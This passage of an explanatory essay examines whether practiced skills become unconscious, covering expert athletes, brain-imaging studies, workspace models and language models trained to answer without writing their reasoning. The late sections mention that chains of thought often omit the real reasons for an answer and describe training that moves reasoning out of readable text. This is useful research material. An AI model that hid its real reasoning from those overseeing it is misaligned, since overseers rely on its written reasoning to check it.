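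Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain offered a compromise in 2016, proposing that practice moves control to a higher level. Pressing the brake reliably slows the car, so a driver no longer has to think about it, but she still has to think about the traffic, which keeps changing. In *Memory systems and the control of skilled action*, Christensen, Sutton and Bicknell argue that most skills never become fully automatic, so the memory people use for facts should keep contributing to them. This fits well with the finding that the skilled golfers thought more about strategy.

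But psychologists who believe in automaticity already accept this much. Toner, Montero and Moran note in *Perils of Automaticity* that these psychologists think automaticity is useful because it lets people attend to strategy instead of mechanics. The compromise differs from that view mainly in holding that experts can still control the mechanics when they need to. Toner and Moran's golfers are some evidence for this, but many experts in the other experiments did worse when they tried. Even if we knew which side was right about control, we still wouldn't know whether the golfer feels her stroke.

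In 2015 Carolyn Dicey Jennings argued that absorbed experts are conscious without attention, a state she calls conscious entrainment. Jennings treats attention as a person's act of giving one thing priority over others. A completely absorbed performer no longer does this, because the activity guides her from one moment to the next. Yet the performer is clearly conscious and may later describe the experience as unusually vivid. If Jennings is right, practice can remove a person's attention to a skill without removing her experience of it, and Baars was wrong to treat the two as going together.

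But people describe absorption as intense concentration. An absorbed golfer processes the putt in preference to the crowd, which is attention as Cowan and colleagues define it. Jennings can reply that the golfer is not directing this process, but then she is claiming only that consciousness does not need deliberate attention, which fewer people would dispute. It is also possible that the golfer is vividly conscious of the ball and the hole but not of her wrists.

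Høffding (2018), in *Expertise, mind wandering, and amnesia*, studied absorbed musicians and concluded that the idea of expertise-induced amnesia explains little about expertise or absorption. One member of the Danish String Quartet described something like a blackout while playing, but also a powerful sense of being present. If both descriptions were accurate, he remembered having the experience but had forgotten its details. A musician who forgot the whole experience could not know he had had it, so such cases may be harder to find.

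### Asking during the movement

Asking people about a movement while they are making it leaves them less time to forget. Human Kinetics' *Pressure for flawless performance creates distractions* describes a 2004 experiment in which Rob Gray had expert baseball batters swing at simulated pitches. When a tone sounded, they had to say whether the bat was moving up or down. Gray predicted that batters would misjudge the bat's direction more often when they were hitting well than when they were in a slump, because they would be monitoring their swing during a slump. The results supported his prediction.

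The batter's answer is better evidence than a written description because it takes only one word and comes almost at once. Similarity to earlier swings also cannot easily explain the result, since the batter does not have to pick this swing out from thousands. But a swing lasts only a fraction of a second, so he still answers after it is over. He may have felt the bat move but forgotten its direction before he could name it, as Sperling's participants forgot most of the letters. The question also made batters hit worse, at least if they were experts, so their answers may not describe a normal swing.

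The soccer players had to answer a similar question, about which side of the foot had touched the ball, and they nearly always gave an answer. With this added task, the experienced players took about a second and a half longer to complete the course with their right foot. They may have dribbled differently to get the information, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what they are aware of when they dribble normally.

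To get around this, experimenters could adapt the surprise test for typists. A golfer could stop her putter on a rare signal and then show how far back it had been, either immediately or after five seconds:

| During a normal stroke | Answer at once | Answer after five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| She feels the movement and soon forgets it | Good | Poor |
| She feels it and stores it among many similar strokes | Good | Good |
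| She does not feel it | Poor | Poor |

The golfer would have to answer with her eyes closed and her hands off the club, because otherwise she could work out the answer from where her hands were. Even an accurate answer would show only that she had access to the club's position. Her brain might have recorded that position without her feeling anything until the signal made her attend to it. Inaccurate answers at both delays would be a problem for Wolfe's explanation, but he could say she forgot the feeling before she could respond. The faster he supposes she forgets, the harder it is for any experiment to distinguish a forgotten feeling from one she never had.

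Little evidence exists so far about skills other than sport. Barr (2024), who set out to study 30 chess players, described expertise-induced amnesia as untested in chess. A record of the game would at least show which of a player's memories were correct, whereas Beilock and Carr could not tell from a golfer's description of how she had held her putter whether she remembered it correctly.

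## Brain activity before and after practice

Researchers can scan a golfer's brain before and after practice without asking her about her stroke. Asking while she swings can change the stroke, and asking later gives her time to forget it. But a scan measures blood flow or electrical activity, which practice can change for reasons unrelated to what she experiences.

### Finding verbs for nouns

In a common test of word retrieval, a person sees a noun such as "knife" and says a verb that goes with it, such as "cut". Raichle, Fiez and colleagues (1994), in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, scanned people doing this with a new list of nouns, with the same list after practice, and with another new list. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. For comparison, people also read the nouns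 aloud. Both tasks involve seeing a word and saying one, so the extra activity in the verb task should come mainly from finding a verb.

Four areas were especially active with a new list: the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes), the left prefrontal cortex, the back of the left temporal lobe, and the right side of the cerebellum. All four were significantly less active after practice. Activity increased in a left visual area and, on both sides of the brain, in the cortex around the fold that separates the temporal lobe from the frontal lobe. After less than 15 minutes of practice, finding a verb and repeating a noun used indistinguishable circuits in the cortex. The second new list reversed these changes.

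A new list of nouns restored the original brain activity, which should not have happened if people had only become tired or used to the scanner. They had learned something about the particular nouns they practiced, just as Logan's participants had about the letters they practiced.

The participants may have learned the answers. Someone who sees "knife" for the first time might think of "cut", "stab" and "spread" and have to choose one. People who practice one list tend to settle on the same verb for each noun, so after several rounds they can just remember "cut". Raichle and colleagues concluded that people can use two distinct circuits for this task. That fits a change of method, from choosing a verb to remembering one, better than a single process that has become unconscious.

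Baars cites this study in support of his theory, treating the new task as conscious and the practiced one as unconscious. But the practiced task resembled repeating a word, and a person who sees "knife" and says "knife" is normally aware of the word and of saying it. If people no longer experience a search for a verb after practice, it is probably because they no longer search for one.

*The neural correlates of consciousness* (1998) also uses skill learning to look for brain activity that accompanies consciousness. It describes marked qualitative differences between the circuits used for the new task and the practiced one, including increases and decreases from baseline activity. In this contrast too, the process changes along with what the person experiences.

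### A simulated workspace

A task could also stop needing the global workspace while its basic steps continue. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) simulated how this might happen, using the Stroop task. Cohen and colleagues' earlier network had units for the instructions "name the color" and "read the word", but the new network had to learn the rule from its errors.

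The network's specialized processors were units for four printed words, four ink colors and four spoken names. Each word and each color had a direct connection to its name, and the connections from words were stronger. It also had workspace units, with partly random connections to the processors and to one another. An active pattern of workspace units could amplify the signal from one processor and suppress the signal from another.

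Suppose the word GREEN sends a signal of strength 3 and its red ink sends a signal of strength 2. Without the workspace, the network outputs "green". If a workspace pattern raises the color signal by half and halves the word signal, the color signal becomes 3 and the word signal becomes 1.5, so the network outputs "red".

Two further signals determined when the workspace became active. A reward signal marked each answer as right or wrong. A wrong answer temporarily weakened the connections between the workspace units that were active at the time, which made another pattern likely to replace theirs. A vigilance signal, V, made the whole workspace more or less responsive. After a correct answer, V fell by a tenth of its value. After an error, it rose by half the distance to its maximum of 1:

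correct: V → 0.9V

error: V → V + 0.5(1 − V)

Workspace activity falls gradually over many correct answers but returns immediately after an error. If V starts at 1, twenty correct answers in a row reduce it to about 0.12. A single error then raises it to 0.56, and it takes about 15 more correct answers to bring it back down.

Dehaene and colleagues gave the network two easy tasks and then, without warning, the hard one:

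| Stage | Workspace activity | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a color with no word present | Not needed | Correct |
| Reading a word in a conflicting color | Not needed | Correct |
| First attempts to name the color of a conflicting word | Appears suddenly | Wrong, because the network keeps reading |
| Search for a rule, about 30 trials | Varies from trial to trial | Mixed |
| Effortful performance | High and stable | Correct, but any lapse in the workspace causes an error |
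| Routine performance | Fades, then disappears | Correct |

During the effortful stage, each error triggered an intense burst of workspace activity. Meanwhile, rewards slowly strengthened the direct connections from colors to names and weakened those from words to names. In the example, the color signal might rise from 2 to 3.5 while the word signal falls from 3 to 2.5, so the color signal is now stronger without help from the workspace.

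In the simulation, the step from red ink to "red" happens both before and after practice, and only the workspace's contribution ends. If workspace activity makes a step conscious, the simulation shows that a workspace theory can explain how a practiced step continues unconsciously, which is close to what Baars needs. In alphabet arithmetic, by contrast, the counting itself seems to stop.

People probably don't learn the Stroop task in quite this way, however. The network receives the same input whether the task is to read the word or name the color, so once the workspace is inactive, the stronger connection determines the response. A network that names conflicting colors without its workspace should therefore have trouble reading the words. But when MacLeod had people practice naming colors for up to ten days, the colors did not start to interfere with reading.

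The model predicts that areas rich in workspace neurons will be active when a task is new, become less active as it turns routine, and become more active again after an error or a change of task. Dehaene and colleagues point out that the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, show this pattern. One of the studies they cite, the verb experiment, was published four years before the model, so the model explains that result after the fact. They limit the model to effortful tasks, and suggest only that strong workspace activity might go with a feeling of conscious effort.

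### A control network that becomes less active

Walter Schneider, whose search experiments with Shiffrin separated controlled from automatic processing, later studied the brain activity behind both. In 2005, he and Jason Chein combined earlier imaging studies with their own experiment and found that practice reduces activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas, whether people are learning verbal or nonverbal material. In *The Brain's Learning and Control Architecture* (2012), they divide learning among three systems. A representation system learns associations, such as the one between "knife" and "cut". A cognitive control network directs attention while people perform a newly learned task. A metacognitive system sets up new routines, monitors how well they are going, and manages switches between activities.

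Baars expects practice to reduce awareness, control and monitoring together, because all three depend on the workspace. If Chein and Schneider are right that separate systems handle control and monitoring, a person might stop directing attention to each step but still check the result, as a typist seems to do when slowing down after hitting a wrong key.

Later studies have mostly found that activity in the control network falls with practice. *Initial learning in the brain*, a 2024 study, compared three ways of learning rules that link stimuli to responses. In all three, activity fell steadily in prefrontal, parietal and visual areas and rose in areas that are usually active at rest. The paper attributes the rise to a falling demand for control, but the participants may also have begun to think about something else.

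A network may still be involved in a task when its activity falls. Yeon (2024) found that learning reduced overall activity in the frontal and parietal network but strengthened the connectivity between its parts. This complicates the idea that a practiced task no longer uses the workspace, since in Dehaene's theory long-distance connections make the workspace global. The parts of the network may have been exchanging information more efficiently, although this kind of connectivity usually means only that activity in different places rises and falls together.

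Parts of the prefrontal cortex also respond differently to practice. *Sustained involvement of a frontal parietal network* (2005) describes people practicing a task in which they chose responses to positions. The right dorsal prefrontal cortex stayed active throughout. Premotor and parietal areas became less active but remained involved, which suggests that choosing had become easier. The left dorsal prefrontal cortex was active only while the task was new. A psychologist who looked at only one of these areas could conclude, depending on the area, that practice had no effect, made the process more efficient, or eliminated part of it.

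Disrupting a brain area can help show whether it has become more efficient or less involved in a task. In *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*, Jansma, van Raalten and colleagues (2013) applied magnetic pulses to the head while people searched their memory under consistent mapping. If the area still does the same work with less activity, disrupting it should harm practiced and new searches alike. They concluded that practice had reduced the involvement of the left prefrontal cortex. Disruption provides stronger evidence for this than a drop in activity does, but it does not show whether the search became unconscious. People who recognize a target without comparing it with a list would need this area less, regardless of what they experience.

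Most of these experiments cover minutes or a few sessions, while a typist practices for years. In 1992 Richard Haier and colleagues scanned people before and after several weeks of playing the computer game Tetris, and found that their brains used much less energy even though they played far better. A practiced Tetris player still watches every block fall, so this drop is unlikely to measure how much of the game she experiences. In 2020 Eva Berlot and colleagues scanned people four times during five weeks of practice on sequences of finger presses. Activity in premotor and parietal areas fell more for the practiced sequences than for unpracticed ones.

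### What else changes with practice

Some changes in brain activity during a scan come from the passage of time. Landau et al. (2004) found that activity fell within a session although performance did not improve. *Integration and segregation of large-scale brain networks during short-term task automatization* (2016) warns of general changes during a block of trials, and notes that people may also get better at seeing unfamiliar symbols. Unpracticed items late in the session are a good control for the effects of time, and both Raichle's new list and Berlot's unpracticed sequences serve this purpose.

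The effect of speed on the scans is harder to deal with. Suppose a prefrontal area is active for 600 milliseconds each time a person searches for a verb, and practice cuts this to 200. Over 30 answers, the area is active for 6 seconds instead of 18. PET and functional MRI roughly add up activity over time, so the signal might fall by two thirds even though the area responds just as strongly while it is active. Dux and colleagues found that practice speeds up prefrontal processing, which makes this a serious possibility. The practiced person might therefore still be conscious of each choice, but more briefly.

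Setting a fixed pace helps only partly. Berlot and colleagues had people press the keys at the same speed in their first three scans, so faster movements cannot explain the drop in activity there. But someone who says one verb every two seconds may choose it in 200 milliseconds and then wait. To measure the choice, researchers need electrical or magnetic recordings, which can track activity millisecond by millisecond. They also need to know which part of the task has changed. In *Practice Induces Function-Specific Changes in Brain Activity* (2008), van Raalten, Ramsey and colleagues designed a memory search that separates taking in the items from choosing a response, since practice may not affect both equally.

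In *Neural correlates of encoding and expression in implicit sequence learning*, Seidler, Purushotham and colleagues (2005) had people respond to a hidden sequence, and separated the brain activity that accompanies learning from the activity that accompanies better performance. They found that motor areas of the cortex took part in the learning itself.

Practice also reduces effort, but effort is different from experience. Watching a film takes little effort, yet the experience can be vivid. An experimenter could vary effort without practice, for example by using some nouns with one obvious verb and others with several. If "scissors" produced as little prefrontal activity the first time as "knife" did the tenth, practice would not be needed to explain the drop. To test whether people were remembering earlier answers, the experimenter could ask practiced people for a different verb each time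 they saw "knife", so that the noun was familiar but they still had to choose a verb.

The direction of change also depends on what people practice. Patel, Spreng and Turner (2013) note that earlier reviews found both increases and decreases in activity across many brain areas, with different patterns for motor and other tasks. Anyone who claims that fading consciousness always reduces frontal activity would need another explanation for every exception.

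### Whether low activity means no awareness

Dehaene and Naccache, in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), argue that people need consciousness to keep information in mind, to combine operations in a new way, and to start intentional actions spontaneously. A new task may need all three, so we would expect the workspace to be active. They also argue that consciousness requires attention. If so, a practiced step that no longer receives attention is no longer conscious. But for someone like Jennings, who thinks absorbed experts are conscious without attention, a scan showing a loss of attention doesn't settle whether the step is conscious.

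Low prefrontal activity would be good evidence that a step is unconscious only if it were rare during easy conscious tasks. Suppose it occurs in 90% of unconscious tasks and 60% of easy conscious ones. Someone who starts out thinking a practiced task is equally likely to be either should then raise her estimate that it is unconscious to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

The percentages are invented, but repeating nouns is an example of an easy conscious task during which the brain areas used to find verbs are relatively inactive.

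To learn more, researchers have to measure awareness as well as brain activity, and some have done so with hidden sequences. In a 1995 experiment by Scott Grafton, Eliot Hazeltine and Richard Ivry, people pressed keys in response to signals whose positions followed a repeating order. When they also had to count tones, none of them became aware of the order. Without the counting, 7 of 12 did, and learning was accompanied by increased activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, among other areas. Dehaene and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence linking frontal activity with awareness, but the two conditions also differed in attention, so awareness may not explain the increase. Practice also made these people more aware of a pattern they were discovering, whereas Baars's claim is about steps that people were conscious of from the start.

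Another difficulty, as the simulation suggests, is that people who know they will have to describe how they found a verb must keep the details in mind, and that alone could bring the workspace back. The simulated network could name a color without its workspace, but it needed workspace activity when it had to wait until the color had disappeared before answering.

Experimenters could reduce this problem by asking only on rare, unpredictable trials. They could record brain activity until the question, then ask the practiced person whether she had considered another verb or just remembered one. They would need trials with equal response times and an independent sign that she was still choosing, such as slower answers to nouns with several good verbs. If she showed this sign but consistently denied choosing, and the frontal and parietal activity was missing on just those trials, that would be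 much better evidence for Baars than a general decline in activity with practice.

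## Training language models to answer without written steps

Researchers can record every internal value in a language model, whereas they can only infer from a brain scan what a practiced person is computing. They can also train a model to solve problems in writing, retrain it to give only the answers, and look for the unwritten steps in its internal values.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a digit. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers, and produces one token. The model adds this token to the text and runs again to produce the next. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Each of its tokens allows another forward pass and becomes input for later passes, so the model uses the text much as a person uses scratch paper. Distillation means training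 a model on the output of another model, or on its own output from a slower method, usually to get similar answers with less computation.

### Removing the steps a token at a time

To multiply 12 by 34 on paper, a pupil works out 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then adds them to get 408. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a model to write both products before the answer. They reversed the digits of every number because models find it easier to produce the units first, so 48 became 8 4. Then they deleted the first token of the written work from the training examples, trained the model further, and repeated this until only the answer was left:

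| Stage | Written work | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the model has to add 48 to 360 without having written 48. By stage 6, it has to produce 408 directly from the question.

The experiments used longer numbers and removed eight tokens at a time. The model was GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers:

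| Digits in each number | Correct with written steps | Correct after gradual removal | Correct after training on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 7 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The written work for two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, and the model answered 11 times as fast without it. With 11-digit numbers, the model still needed some written steps. When Deng and colleagues removed only part of them, it got over 70% of the answers right and was four times as fast as with the full method.

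Training was unstable. In one run with seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero partway through and then recovered. When Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens at a time instead of eight, training failed. Two runs with nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, yet one model learned to answer directly and the other did not.

Deleting the written work from the end instead of the beginning also gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can do the early steps while it processes the digits of the question, but has only a few positions in which to do the last steps, which depend on earlier results. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a simpler task, replaces the deleted steps with blanks, so that their positions remain available for intermediate calculations.

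Gradual removal was less successful with grade-school word problems. A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved 68% of them with written steps, 51% after gradual removal and 38% after training on answers only. For Phi-3, the figures were 74%, 31% and 28%, so gradual removal helped very little. One likely reason for the weaker results is that multiplication always uses the same operations, while a word problem requires the model to work out which operations to use. This resembles the difference between consistent and varied mapping.

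### Training on the answers alone

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed all the written work at once. They had the model Llama-2-70B-chat solve tasks with various kinds of extra written work, and discarded the work. For most tasks, they kept only the answers it gave consistently. They then trained the same model to give these answers directly:

| Task | Direct answer before training | With extra written work | Direct answer after training |
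|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answering trivia despite biased information in the question | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging two replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Grade-school word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The trained model did better at joining letters than the method that had supplied its answers, partly because the filter removed many bad answers. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. More than half of the first trained model's improvement therefore did not require the extra written work.

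After training, the model's "direct" answers averaged about 25 tokens on the letter task and 50 on the coin task, which is long enough to include some written working. The judging task is a clearer success, because the model went from writing about 2,100 tokens to four.

The training failed completely on word problems, although Mistral 7B had kept much of its accuracy when the written steps were removed gradually. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the different kind of reasoning that math requires. But they trained on only 7,461 problems, without steps, and about 43% of the training answers were wrong. Deng and colleagues had 378,000 training examples that included the steps. The model might have done better with more and cleaner data.

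### How a trained model multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a model that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers through gradual removal of the written steps. It had two layers, the fewest that worked with this method, and got every test problem right. The same network trained only on answers got about 1% right, and a 12-layer network trained that way did no better. Both answer-only networks got about 80% of the digits right, but they never learned the middle ones, which depend on the most digits of the question.

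To find each digit of a product, one can add up the digit products that belong in its column, along with whatever carries over from the column before. Number the places from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers. The total for column k is

Tₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1.

The answer digit is the last digit of Tₖ, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34:

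- units: 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8
- tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1
- hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4

The trained model appears to work in a similar way. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at different positions in the text. When the model produces an answer digit, its second layer retrieves the pairs needed for that column. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* compares this to a well-organized filing system.

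As evidence, Bai and colleagues first trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal values. The probes recovered the column totals much more accurately from the successful model than from the one trained only on answers. The researchers also changed single digits in the question. In the successful model, these changes affected the answer digits they should, but in the other model some of the effects on the middle digits were missing. Finally, they trained a new two-layer model to predict the column totals as well as the answer. It reached 99% accuracy without any training on chains of thought, and it retrieved digit pairs in a similar way to the successful model.

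These results are good evidence that learning the column totals makes the difference. But a probe can find information that a model does not use, and any correct method of multiplying would respond properly to changed digits. A stricter test would alter a stored result inside the model. If someone replaced the model's representation of 2 × 3 with that of 2 × 5 while it was working on 12 × 34, the tens total would rise from 10 to 14, and the model should answer 448.

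*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* argues that transformers fail because ordinary training doesn't teach them to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because people write numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighboring entries, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. This criticism is compatible with Bai and colleagues' finding that their model uses much of its first layer to bring the right digits together.

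In multi-digit multiplication, adding the digit products can be harder for a model than computing them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that wrote the digit products correctly but then had to add as many as nine numbers in a single step. It got every multi-digit multiplication wrong, even though it could add two numbers almost perfectly.

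### Old steps, a new route or stored answers

In alphabet arithmetic, people stopped counting because they remembered the answers. The multiplication model cannot have relied on remembered answers. Bai and colleagues trained it on 80,800 examples, which cover only about 0.1% of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, yet it solved all 1,000 problems in a separate test set. At most it had stored small facts, such as 2 × 3 = 6, as pupils do when they learn their times tables.

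However, according to the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a network that starts by memorizing its training examples can switch to a general method if training continues long after it has fitted them. This is the reverse of what happened in alphabet arithmetic.

The trained model doesn't seem to repeat the written steps either. The written steps for 12 × 34 go through 48 and 360, while the column method goes through 8, 10 and 4. Both use the same four products of digits but group them differently. Bai and colleagues' probes looked for column totals, so the model might also represent 48 somewhere. But the larger model that multiplied nine-digit numbers had 12 layers in place of 246 written tokens, so it could not have worked through them one per layer before starting its answer and must have done many of the steps in parallel.

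Gradually removing the written steps therefore seems to have led the model to a new method built from parts of the old one. If so, comparing the model before and after training is a poor contrastive analysis in Baars's sense, because the process changed as well as the written steps.

Models without this training show fewer signs of intermediate steps. *LLMs do not think step by step in implicit reasoning* reports that probes found hardly any intermediate results in a model answering directly. The paper suggests that the model relied on experience instead of strict reasoning, and it also reports that direct answers were unreliable.

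*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested whether intermediate results appear in the right order. If a model asked for the capital of the country where a book's author was born looks up each fact in turn, the author should become readable in an early layer, the country in a later one and the capital last. But when Llama 3 answered questions with four such links, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, and the first intermediate fact only at about layer 19. The model may have guessed the answer early from familiar associations, then either confirmed it or happened to be right. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes models as combining step-by-step reasoning with such shortcuts, and as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics".

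These findings are consistent with the multiplication study, because training affects which intermediate results a model has. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes models that reason in internal values instead of words. It trains each hidden step separately so that a decoder can turn it into a written expression, which lets people read the steps even though the model doesn't write them.

### How much a model can do without writing

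A forward pass has the same number of layers however long the problem is, which limits how many sequential steps a model can take. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this limit with a task equivalent to turning an object that has 60 possible orientations. The model reads a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so the model can't find the answer just by counting how often each one occurs.

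Small models that wrote down each intermediate orientation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When He and colleagues replaced this written work with meaningless text, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance. Models that wrote no steps could follow only part of a long list:

| Layers | Rotations followed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

The models followed more rotations than they had layers, so they must have combined several at once. For example, a layer could combine the first rotation with the second and, at the same time, the third with the fourth. Additional layers helped, but each model failed on sequences of rotations beyond a certain length, even though its training had included the correct orientation after every rotation.

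He and colleagues prove that training cannot remove this kind of limit from any transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models. They point out that the limit also applies to models trained by gradual removal. However, the proof concerns what happens as problems get longer and longer, so it does not establish how long a problem a particular large model can solve directly.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but that five-digit ones are too hard for frontier models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. For additions, it got 98.4% right with maximal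 reasoning and 76.6% with minimal reasoning.

After training that gradually removed the written steps, GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, could multiply nine-digit numbers. But it had specialized in this one task, with a separate set of training problems for each length of number. A person who learns long multiplication with four-digit numbers can use it on five-digit ones. Testing the trained models on longer numbers than those in their training problems would show whether their method is equally general.

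Other tasks need little or no written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three models to 32 tokens, and they still scored between 68% and 95% on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and ARC. The limit allows up to 32 forward passes, so the models could have done some reasoning in words, but probably not much.

On harder mathematics, He and colleagues found that erasing the chain of thought reduced the accuracy of several models by 52 to 82 percentage points. They also cut chains short and made the models answer immediately. With half of its chain, one model solved 33% of a set of competition problems, but that half already contained the answers to 38% of them. This suggests that the model rarely had the answer before writing it down.

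### Whether this is like human practice

Yu and colleagues compare their method to learning a route to work. A driver plans her first trips consciously, and after many repetitions the driving becomes "compiled" into the subconscious. Deng's earlier paper, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), likens a model that skips the written steps to people who have internalized a concept and go straight to the conclusion. *EFT-CoT* (2026), which trains a model to respond to people in emotional distress, describes removing the written steps as turning "slow thinking" into "fast intuition".

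Writers disagree about how the psychological terms apply to language models. "System 1" usually means fast, automatic thinking, and "System 2" slow, deliberate thinking. Yu and colleagues classify a model's direct answer as System 1, but Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models System 2 machines because they produce text one token at a time.

How closely distillation resembles practice depends on the method. In Deng's 2023 method, a teacher model writes out the steps, and other models learn to imitate its internal states and to answer from them. The student model never solves the problems in writing first, so no skill of its own has become automatic. The 2024 methods are closer to human practice because they retrain a model that could already solve the problems in writing. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the model even learns from its own earlier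 solutions.

People usually drop a step when they no longer need it. Deng and colleagues instead deleted steps on a schedule, and accuracy sometimes collapsed as a result. People can also return to the slow method, as Logan's participants did when they saw new letters, but a model trained to give only answers may have lost the ability to write out the steps. Deng and colleagues suggest training models to answer both with and without written steps, so that users can choose between visible reasoning and a fast answer.

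A chain of thought also differs from a person's report. A typist who fails to report a keystroke has still pressed the key, but a model's written step is part of the calculation because later steps use it as input. If the model stops writing a step such as 48, that step no longer happens in the same form, and researchers have to find out what replaced it. He and colleagues also cite evidence that chains often leave out the true reasons for an answer, so the written steps are not always a reliable account of the calculation.

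The absence of written steps is not by itself evidence about a model's experience. A pupil who no longer writes "carry 1" may still say it to herself, and her teacher cannot tell from the page whether she does. If the model has any experiences, they need not correspond to the words it writes. Training removes a record that other people could read, but the model may still have intermediate results in a form it could put into words. They might be in the J-space, the part of a model's internal activity that Gurnee and colleagues identified in 2026 as representing words the model is disposed to say.

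## Which computations in a language model bypass its reportable representations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that looks for words a model could say but has not written. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that some tasks depend on these words and others do not, even when both need the same information.

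### Reading and swapping words inside a model

A language model keeps an internal state for each token, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The state after the last layer determines which token comes next. States in the middle layers are much harder to interpret.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret them by their effects. They calculate how a small change to the state at one layer would change the state after the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They then average over a thousand texts:

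J = average of ∂(final state at token t′) / ∂(state at token t), for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the weights that normally turn the final state into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. If the state points strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to output "spider", now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

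Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose a small change raises the score for "spider" by 4 in one text and lowers it by 4 in another. Its average effect is zero, so it does not contribute to the direction for "spider". A change that raises the score by 2 in both texts does contribute.

The J-space is the part of the model's activity that a few of these directions can account for, usually no more than 25 at a time. It explains at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

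The researchers also swapped words in the J-space, because finding a word there does not prove that the model uses it. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", a swap leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before the swap and 6 after, although neither animal's name appeared in the text. On 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced, 70% of the time, the answer that fit the new word.

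Gurnee and colleagues tested whether other representations of an unspoken concept, such as a spider, would work as well as those found with the J-lens. They represented each concept by the model's average activity on texts that implied it. Only about 10–15% of the variance in these representations lay in the J-space, yet swapping that part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping all the rest. Swapping the rest while holding the concept's J-space part fixed worked only 6% of the time. Most of what the model represents about spiders is therefore outside the J-space, but the model relies mainly on the small part it could put into words when it answers a question about a spider's legs.

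### Three results in one forward pass

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. They ranked the numbers in its J-space at the last token of the problem. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 all started to rise about a third of the way through the network. They reached the top in the order a person would calculate them, with 42 following 21 by about 8% of the network's depth and 49 coming first only in the final layers. When the researchers altered the model's activity at different depths, each result mattered at about the depth where the J-lens had shown it.

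Before producing a single token, the model had therefore gone through intermediate results that it could have reported, like the pupil who still says "carry 1" to herself. The experiment does not show what happens to steps when training removes them from the written output, because the researchers did not compare Opus 4.5 with an earlier version that wrote them out.

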